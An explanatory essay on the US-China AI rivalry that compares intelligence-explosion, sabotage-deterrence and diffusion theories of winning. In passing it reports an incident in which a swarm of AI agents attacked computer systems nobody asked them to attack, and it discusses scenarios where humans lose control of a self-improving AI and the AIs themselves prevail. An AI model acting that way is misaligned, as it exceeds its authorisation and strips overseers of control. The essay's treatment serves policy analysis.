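# What it means to win the AI competition between states

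## The contest and the words used to describe it

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence. Politicians, executives and analysts often describe the two countries as being in a race, but disagree about who is winning. They are measuring different things, so better data would not settle the disagreement.

People who accept the same figures can still name different winners, depending on whether they compare AI models or factories. The United States leads in the best AI models. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay, estimated that the leading American developers were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. A comparison of factories may well favor China, which installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to Froman, in *China,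 the United States, and the AI Race*. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects small Chinese AI applications to run or assist all of China's robots. The number of robots is a crude measure of AI use, however, because many industrial robots just repeat a fixed motion.

The problem remains even if we narrow the question to technology. In January 2026 President Trump said that America was leading China "by a lot" in AI. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, checked the claim for PolitiFact and rated it half-true, because America had a commanding lead in chips but Chinese models were only a few months behind. By September Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that China was catching up fast. They quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called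 the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

### The competitors

In the United States, companies build the leading models. The government influences those companies and their foreign rivals by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, speeding up permits for data centres and buying AI for its own agencies. The Chinese government also leaves most model-building to companies, but it goes further in telling industry to use the models. Froman describes a Chinese plan to spread AI across the whole industrial sector, backed by incentives and sanctions, and finds no American counterpart.

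OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build the strongest American models and mostly sell access to them over the internet. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry runs on. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build models and Huawei designs chips. As Chan and Castillo note, American-led restrictions keep China from getting some of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

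Other countries are suppliers, customers and regulators. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Several Gulf states buy chips in bulk and build data centres for them. The European Union regulates the AI that companies sell in its market, wherever it comes from. Few people call any of them contenders, though Taiwan or the Netherlands could slow either the United States or China.

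### The vocabulary

The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. It includes the newest paid version of ChatGPT but not the program that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. Which models qualify depends on the test. Under a voluntary American framework for AI developers, the National Security Agency will decide which new models count as frontier models, using a benchmark that the government keeps secret, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

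*Compute* is the processing power available for training and running models. A warehouse full of specialised chips has far more of it than a laptop, and answering each chatbot question uses some. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines without patient records leaving the building.

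A *general-purpose technology* is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving. The usual example is electricity, which runs lamps, refrigerators and lifts. Many economists put AI in this class. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, public bodies and households. For example, an AI note-taker diffuses when a dental practice buys it and the dentists use it for every patient, not when a company launches it.

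*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. AGI could take over the job of an office worker who does the books, answers complaints and drafts contracts, without anyone rebuilding it for each task. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program already beats every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligent system would have a similar lead over humans in law, chemistry, persuasion and military planning as well.

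American officials have lately given this last word another meaning. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the drafters took their definition from an existing statute on AI. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set, which includes spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Meanwhile, Giella found, agencies mix the two terms, and Congressman Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "super intelligence"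 for models that meet or come close to the older, stricter definition.

The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page opens by saying that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. In the statutory sense, this means a race in AI generally. The rest of the page fits that reading, since it ties success to having the largest "SI ecosystem" and never mentions AGI. A reader who knows the technical sense would instead take the opening as a promise to build a machine that outthinks everyone.

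### Where the line for AGI lies

Even people who use "AGI" carefully mean different things by it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Froman says Americans tend to define their goal as AI that improves itself, surpasses human cognitive power and can carry out real knowledge work. A system that matched the best accountants and lawyers but could not improve itself would meet the first definition but not the second. Anyone defining AGI must also choose whether to compare the system with an average worker or an expert, and whether it only has to pass examinations or must hold down a job for months without supervision. None of these choices has an obviously right answer, and nobody has the authority to settle them.

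The definition of AGI greatly affects when people think it arrives. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who maintain that AGI already exists, two of them writing as early as 2023. They also cite a survey from the same year in which 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. Part of the difference arises because the survey asked about "nearly all" tasks, while many definitions of AGI say "most", and many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier. Still, if informed people disagree about whether AGI is already here or two decades away, reaching it cannot do much to settle which state has won.

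A race between states needs a finish line that both sides recognise. The moon race had one, and in 1969 anyone with a television could watch Americans cross it. A government that announced it had reached AGI would be relying partly on its own definition, which its rival could reject or claim to have met earlier. Froman doubts that agreeing on a definition would settle much. If both countries reach AGI, perhaps six months apart, Froman asks what the winner would do in those months to put itself in a categorically different position.

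Some researchers expect AI to speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes an enormous one, a process they call an intelligence explosion. In that case nobody would have to agree on what AGI is, because the leader's advantage would show in its effects. The important moment would be when the lead became a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it was large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The vagueness of "AGI" makes it hard to tell who is ahead, but it does not by itself refute the view that there is a race to AGI. These researchers' argument for that view depends on whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

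### Three kinds of contest

The word "race" fits a contest best when some event ends it and coming first is what counts. The contest to reach the moon was close to this. *AI's global race in the dark*, a July 2025 Axios article, says that after the moon contest ended, the United States and the Soviet Union both retreated from further human exploration of space for decades.

A continuing rivalry for relative position has no event that settles it. Two navies, or two car exporters, can trade places for a century, and no lead is guaranteed to last. One side rises in the ranking only as the other falls. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a rivalry of this kind. Axios describes it as a decades-long stalemate that cost fortunes and brought the planet near catastrophe more than once.

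In some activities, rank also does not matter because everyone can gain or everyone can lose. In medical research, for example, a vaccine from one country protects people in the other, and a virus that escapes from a laboratory endangers both. Rendall and colleagues place advanced AI partly in this category. They argue that at most one side could win a race to AGI or superintelligence, but that if humans lose control of a superintelligent system, all of humanity loses, including the country that was ahead.

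The kind of contest AI is matters in practice, most of all for deciding whether to slow down. In a race, a runner who stops before the finish line forfeits. In a long rivalry, a country that pauses gives up some position and may win it back. In a contest that everyone can lose together, a joint pause could leave everyone better off. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of other AI companies publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). His answer combined two kinds of contest, since keeping a lead belongs to a rivalry and winning belongs to a race. Amodei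 was worried about the third kind, so the two men could have agreed entirely about how far ahead America was and still disagreed about slowing down.

### What "leading" can mean

"Leadership" can mean having the best technology, using it more than anyone else, or getting what one wanted from it. Each of three hospitals in a region could call itself the leading one if the first owned the best scanner, the second scanned the most patients, and the third had the patients who lived longest.

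Countries can also have the best technology without it helping them win. The United States built the first atomic bomb to get one before Nazi Germany did, but Germany surrendered before the Americans had revealed or used it, so the bomb played no part in that victory.

Official language tends to run these meanings together. The administration writes on the White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* page that whoever has the largest ecosystem will set the global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits. The size of an ecosystem is a matter of how many people build on and use a country's AI, whereas standards and security are outcomes. To claim that a large ecosystem brings those outcomes, the administration needs a *theory of victory*, an account of how an advantage leads to a desired outcome despite the rival's response, and the page offers none. Rivals do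 respond, as Beijing did shortly before Froman wrote, when it extended its export controls to rare-earth magnets and the know-how for making them and so gained leverage over the supply chains for advanced computing.

A theory of victory also needs an *end state*, the lasting situation that a competitor would accept as a win. People who talk about the AI race seldom describe one.

### A short history of the slogan

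The race language is older than ChatGPT. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly, though people rarely quote that part.

Later speakers defined winning differently. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. In March 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told an Axios audience that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", which defines victory as a supplier would. Axios noted that the talk of beating China came largely from inside the industry. The companies had a reason to talk this way, because they were arguing for chip controls and infrastructure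 spending, but that does not make them wrong.

The Trump administration made the slogan official in July 2025 with a plan titled "Winning the Race". At an event named "Winning the AI Race", Trump said that America had started the race and was going to win it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international AI diplomacy, none of which sets a point at which the race would be won. That November, Trump's order setting up a programme of AI for science described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (the text is in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). In September 2026, around the time of his reply to Amodei's call, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

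Taken literally, that last version is close to a tautology, because it doesn't say what the prize is. Listeners have to supply one, and they give four main answers. Some say the winner will be whoever builds AGI or superintelligence first, since the lead might then grow too large for anyone to close. Others expect the advantage to go to the country whose firms, public bodies and households use AI most widely, even if the best models come from elsewhere. A third answer, suggested by Lehane's remark about rails, is that winning means supplying the chips, models and standards on which the rest of the world runs. Still others deny that there is a single race to win.

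## Winning as reaching general AI first

Some people expect the first country to reach AGI or superintelligence to win. They care more about the months afterward than the moment itself, because an intelligence explosion could then turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of this view, traces much of it to American policymakers and think tanks.

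The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI projects in general rather than countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it to argue for American victory over China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country might dominate the world this way, but they expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

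### AI that does AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Bostrom wrote that a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. After a point he calls the crossover, the system itself supplies much of that effort, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. He thought a fast or moderate rise in intelligence was likely and a slow one possible. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes this argument as among the most controversial in the book and disagrees with it.

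Aschenbrenner estimated the scale of this process in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Algorithms have been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes about a third of the computation it took a year earlier. A few hundred people at each leading company produce these improvements. Aschenbrenner estimates that once AI can do their job, a company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers on the chips available by the late 2020s. These automated researchers would not need robots or laboratories, because nearly all AI research happens on computers.

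Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in researchers to speed up research only tenfold, which would fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. That decade of progress would amount to five orders of magnitude, about the size of the jump from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner compares to the jump from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same tenfold figure for an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without human researchers.

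The main reason for estimating no more than a tenfold speed-up is a shortage of chips. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same machines. Aschenbrenner credits the best version of this objection to a friend, James Bradbury, who argues that thousands of academics already study machine learning yet add little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that until recently most of them did not even work on language models. Automated researchers would also waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that they could cut the compute used on most projects by a factor of three to ten if they avoided bugs and ran only the most informative tests. The tenfold speed-up is thus an informed guess at the top of that range.

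Ideas also get harder to find. The process can sustain itself only if each tenfold improvement makes the next one less than ten times as hard. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improve a hundredfold in four years, while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold in that time. If ten times the effort makes algorithms a hundred times better, and that allows a hundred times as many automated researchers, the process speeds up. But the companies were also buying far more chips during those years, and some of the hundredfold gain may have come from the extra experiments. More efficient algorithms would let each experiment use less computing power, as Aschenbrenner says, which would gradually ease the shortage of chips, though nobody knows by how much. Even if the process stopped sustaining itself, Aschenbrenner expects the one-off boost from so many new researchers to be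 worth several orders of magnitude.

### How much of the research AI does now

Aschenbrenner expected AI to speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by at least three times a year later, and by ten times in 2028 or 2029. The companies' own reports suggest that the first stage has begun. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

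In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar warning in September and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. AI companies have a commercial interest in describing their products as powerful, but much less commercial reason to ask for rules that would hold those products back.

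A completion rate of 46% is far too low for a tenfold speed-up. If those tasks made up all of AI research and agents finished their share instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the work would go at most 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work, even if it did that share instantly. The real gain is probably smaller than 1.9 times, since staff may give agents jobs they expect the agents to manage, and longer projects are harder than four-hour tasks. In the terms of Hendrycks and colleagues, this is AI-assisted research and not yet a recursion. However, the rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, close to Aschenbrenner's schedule.

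### How a small lead grows

The next step is easiest to follow with some simple mathematics, offered here as an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that capability grows exponentially, as e^(gt), where t is time and g is the rate of growth. A follower T months behind stands where the leader stood T months ago, at e^(g(t−T)). Dividing the first by the second shows that the follower trails by a factor of

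e^(gT).

The factor doesn't depend on the time t. As long as g stays the same, two countries could remain six months apart for decades without the leader's advantage growing. If g rises, the same six-month lag gives the leader a larger advantage. If research runs ten times faster, for example, six months brings as much progress as five years at today's pace. With Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithms, the leader's advantage then rises from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 316.

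This assumes that the leader speeds up while the follower is still six months behind. The table covers the case where the follower speeds up too. In this case, research becomes ten times faster once a country fully automates it, the follower reaches this threshold six months after the leader, and each country's fast phase lasts a year before the easy gains run out and the old pace returns. Capability at the threshold is set to 1.

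| Months since the leader reached the threshold | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 316 | 1 | 316 times |
| 12 | 100,000 | 316 | 316 times |
| 18 | 178,000 | 100,000 | 1.8 times |

The gap stops widening in the sixth month, when the follower speeds up, and starts to close only when the leader slows down. The leader is more than a hundred times ahead for about nine months. By the eighteenth month, the ratio is back to what it was before the sprint. If the fast phase never ended, the leader would stay 316 times ahead. If the follower never sped up, perhaps for lack of chips, the leader would be about 56,000 times ahead after a year. If the follower stole the leader's model, the gap could close almost immediately, which is why Aschenbrenner wants American companies to tighten their security. How quickly rivals catch up in practice is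 a separate question with its own evidence.

These factors measure the efficiency of algorithms and are not ratios of power. A factor of 316 is about two and a half orders of magnitude, half of what Aschenbrenner equates with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That would be a big difference between two countries' AI, but whether it would be enough to dominate a rival depends on what the leader could do with its more advanced AI.

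Bostrom's own version of the argument does not need a threshold. While growth is accelerating, a follower on the same path falls further and further behind. As Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*, a project that starts just behind the leader might be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom noted that the leading projects in past technological contests were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, so the argument can start from an ordinary lead. But it does not make every lead decisive. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if Chinese AI always remained nearly as good as American AI, it would hardly matter that the United States had reached superintelligence a week earlier.

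In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that AI would be so different from other technologies. A small group with a new technology usually sells it, or the rest of the world overtakes the group by doing more research. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

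The objection is weaker against a country than against a company. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a threefold increase would match the rest of the world. But Christiano's main point still applies, because the leading country needs a jump large and sudden enough that others cannot copy it in time. Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a more gradual acceleration would be enough, but realised a few months later that a key argument was flawed, and eventually explained the flaw in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The case for winning by being first is much stronger if the acceleration is abrupt.

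### From a lead to dominance

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination", which requires much more than having the strongest army. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A country with what they call subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those weapons and subject its rivals to its will.

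Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology Aschenbrenner puts 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. In a very rapid intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner says, even a lead of months might be enough.

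The comparison leaves out manufacturing. Before the war, the coalition had built its guided bombs and stealth aircraft in quantity and trained people to use them. A country whose AI designed the weapons of 2050 would still have to produce them, and China installs almost nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics and then fill the leading country's factories with robots, but acknowledges that this could take a few years.

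Economic growth would take even longer to give the leader a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country with superintelligence could grow by 30% a year or more. After a decade at 30%, its economy would be nearly 14 times larger, while the economy of a rival growing at 3% would be only a third larger. But after one year, the leader's economy would have grown by 30%. If the lead lasted only about as long as in the table above, the leader would have to get its decisive advantage from something faster than growth.

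Cyber operations are the most obvious way to exploit a brief lead, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking good enough to shut down a military that lacks superintelligence. The leader could also hack the follower's AI projects. Delaney includes this in the case for a decisive advantage, because interfering with adversaries' AI development would give the leader time to build up an economic and military advantage. This seems to be the strongest form of the argument, because the leader only has to use a brief lead to stop the follower from catching up, not to win a war.

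Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones to disable launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this before the rival noticed and acted. A state can protect its nuclear command systems from hackers by keeping them off every network, and an attack by miniature drones would probably miss some launchers, possibly leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. A conventional war can be won despite some failures, but an attempt to disarm a nuclear power has to work almost completely, and the attacker could not rehearse it. A country might therefore be far ahead in AI and in most weapons and still be unable to dictate terms to China or Russia.

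### Whether a rival would wait

A rival that believed this argument would have a strong reason to act before the leader got too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country racing towards superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would try to disable the project. They could start by spying, then corrupt training runs with the help of hackers or blackmailed insiders, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Burying data centres would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They oppose an American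 Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China could see it by satellite and would respond.

Aschenbrenner sees the same incentive, and warns of attempts to knock out a rival's computers before its lead becomes permanent. But he hopes for a lead so clear that China gives up. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. The disagreement is largely about timing. China might take the deal if, by the time it concluded that it had lost, it could no longer do anything about it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to reach that conclusion earlier, while sabotage would still work.

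Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that sabotage would restrain the leader, assuming the United States is ahead. This is the product of the probabilities he gives to three steps: China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%), China would then act and delay American development by at least six months (60%), and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

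The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they help show where the argument is uncertain. China might hold back because it fears retaliation or expects to follow quickly, or it might never find a clear moment to act because progress came in small steps. A 25% chance is too low to support the claim that sabotage already restrains the superpowers. It is still a serious risk to any plan for winning, since a six-month delay would erase the entire lead in the example above.

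The three accounts also differ over who would win. Aschenbrenner assumes that the government that builds superintelligence can control it with enough care. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group with one to set up a single worldwide authority, so the project that came first might not be the one that ruled. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who started a full-throttle recursion would probably lose control of it, and that the AIs themselves could then win.

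### A lead as time for safety

This danger has produced a different reason for wanting to be ahead, which is that the leader can slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner writes that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving much of the available compute to safety research. The United States could do this with a two-year lead, but Aschenbrenner thinks that with a two-month lead it would almost certainly keep racing for fear of China. Bostrom has since come to a similar view. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a recommendation to move quickly to advanced AI and then pause briefly, because researchers learn most about safety from the actual systems.

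Amodei has turned the idea into a programme. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, which can also do harm. In an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate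 with authoritarian ones.

Amodei (2026) still opposes letting China go first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejected a halt in development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The November essay called for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It also called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic regards those controls as the basis of the American lead. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for the company that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap.

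Amodei wants slower progress, a continued American lead and restrictions on China's chips, but critics doubt that these aims are compatible. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that a very large American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act. China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. It would also have little reason to slow down alongside a country that was withholding chips to stay ahead. Bauschard also finds Amodei's assumptions inconsistent, because Amodei fears in writing about safety that AI will escape human control, yet treats the same systems in writing about China as weapons that the state owning them can reliably control.

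Amodei proposes that companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. They could then do so without China's agreement, and China could not use the pause to overtake them. On this reasoning, export controls support the slowdown, because having fewer chips puts China further behind and lets American companies slow down for longer.

Dan Wang's estimate put the American lead at six to nine months, but Amodei wants a year or two for safety work. If American companies used up the whole lead, they would still have less time than he wants and would no longer be ahead. Amodei can have both the time and the lead only if China slows down too, either by agreement or because of export controls. If the controls delayed China by as much time as the Americans spent on safety, the three aims would be compatible. Whether they would delay China that much is an empirical question,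 and Bauschard's worry about the closing window would remain even if they did.

The proposed speed limits might ease that worry. In an early 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), Amodei predicted a "unipolar world", at least for a time, if China could not get millions of chips. Amodei suggested that the United States could make this advantage last by using AI to build smarter AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* Amodei now wants the law to restrain that process. In the formula, a speed limit keeps g low, so a six-month lead remains worth about six months of ordinary progress. The country ahead would give up most of its chance of dominance, so the country behind would have less reason to attack. Each government would need to be able to check that the other was keeping to the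 limit, which Amodei acknowledges would be hard.

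## Winning as using AI most widely across the economy

If neither country can turn a lead of a few months into dominance, both will have broadly similar AI for decades, and the difference between them will depend on how they use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the fullest case for this view. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is mostly about steam, machine tools and computers, but it draws lessons for AI. In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview with the South China Morning Post, he contrasts an "innovation sprint" to AGI, which would end in a few years, with a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line.

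Winning in this sense means keeping productivity growing faster than a rival's for long enough to become the leading economy. Even small differences in growth add up: if one economy grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, after 30 years the first will have grown by about a third relative to the second. Ding argues that military and diplomatic influence follow from long-run growth. A country can lose its lead, so this is a continuing rivalry rather than a race.

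### Two theories of technology and power

Ding argues against the leading-sector theory, which holds that a country pulls ahead of others by pioneering a new, fast-growing industry, keeping competitors out for as long as it can, and using the proceeds to extend its lead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, that great powers had historically reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes the theory will pay for elite research, choose industries to dominate and try to stop its inventions from leaking abroad.

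Ding thinks general-purpose technologies have mattered more, because their benefits reach far beyond the industry that makes them. A new dye mostly enriches dye-makers and their customers, while a better machine for cutting metal improves rifles, sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. The firms that make these products don't have to be in the country that invented the machine.

The benefits take a long time to arrive. Ding notes that electrification raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, partly because engineers first had to develop complementary inventions such as the steam turbine. Factories also had to change. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and far more from putting small motors on individual machines and rearranging the factory around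 the flow of work.

Ding's theory gives ordinary engineers the main role in this adapting. He uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, courses and technical associations that teach large numbers of people to work with a new technology. In Kuo's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ding said that technological leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on connecting it to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

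The two theories lead to different expectations, which Ding checks against three industrial revolutions.

| What to look at | If leading industries decide | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
| When growth picks up | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Where the winner is ahead | Inventing and early production | Use throughout the economy |
| Which industries become more productive | A few new ones | Many, both old and new |
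| Which training matters most | Elite expertise in the new industry | Widespread engineering skills |

### Britain, America and Japan

Both theories predict that Britain would win the first industrial revolution, so its success alone doesn't show which is right. If Britain won by dominating cotton textiles and steam engines, as the leading-sector theory holds, it should have pulled away soon after inventing the machinery. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning frame and James Watt his improved steam engine in 1769, but Ding dates Britain's rise to preeminence to the early nineteenth century, at least a generation later. He also finds that mechanisation spread through many trades, which fits his theory better than a boom confined to cotton would.

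On skills, he compares the institutions that trained engineers. France had eminent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had a large class of mechanics and civil engineers, whose associations put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Many mechanics attended evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. But most of these institutes date from the 1820s or later, when mechanisation was already well under way, so they may have been a result of it as much as a cause.

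The second industrial revolution is a better test because the theories predict different winners. Germany dominated the new chemical industry, including most of the world's production of synthetic dyes, and other countries envied its universities. The United States still became the most productive economy, though a theory based on leading industries would have predicted Germany. By standard historical estimates, American output per person had overtaken Britain's by 1913, while Germany's was still only about three-quarters of Britain's.

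Ding attributes the American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from one manufacturing industry to the next. American firms also used basic chemical processes more widely than German firms did, although Germany had better chemists. But America had other advantages, including cheap land, abundant minerals and a vast domestic market. Any of these could have made its workers more productive, and the size of the market also made specialised machinery worth buying. Ding's explanation fits the record better than the leading-sector explanation, but it is harder to separate from the effects of these other advantages.

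In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and were very strong in other new industries, so the leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would have become the leading economy. Ding's theory predicts that this would happen only if computers also spread through the rest of the Japanese economy. He compares how widely each country's industries adopted computers and how many software engineers each country trained, and the United States was ahead on both. Computers did little for Japan's service industries, while American productivity surged in the 1990s.

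*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable of reviews with a reply from Ding, includes a disagreement about how much the Japanese case proves. One reviewer, the political scientist David Kang, argues that Japan was always too small to match the American economy. With perhaps a third of America's population, it would have needed three times America's output per person. Kang also blames Japan's later stagnation on its unwillingness to reform. Ding replies that Japan had about half of America's population, and that its output per person reached around 85% of the American level and its total output 71%.

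Ding is right about the population, but his two output figures must come from different methods. A country with half the people and 85% of the output per person would have an economy about 43% as large. The 71% figure presumably uses market exchange rates from when the yen was very strong. So Kang is right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy. But Ding is mainly trying to explain productivity, and Japan's size doesn't explain why its output per person stopped catching up.

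China is close to winning under Kang's definition, but under Ding's it is further away than Japan ever was. Kang points out that China, with four times America's population, can match the American economy with a quarter of its output per person. Ding prefers a measure of power that combines total output with output per person, since a large population also requires heavy government spending on welfare and domestic security. China's economy is about 65% the size of America's, or roughly 16% per person. One version of this measure multiplies the two, which gives China about a tenth of the American level, whereas Japan's figures would have given it about 60%.

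### The diffusion deficit

Countries that invent a lot usually also use a lot of new technology, because inventors have a head start and foreigners struggle to copy know-how that nobody has written down. But some countries are better at one than the other. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that in these cases adoption predicts a country's future growth better than invention does. A country with a "diffusion deficit" is strong in invention and weak in adoption, so it is less likely to keep rising than its inventions alone would suggest. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quotes his term for the opposite condition, a "diffusion surplus", which the United States had in the late nineteenth century.

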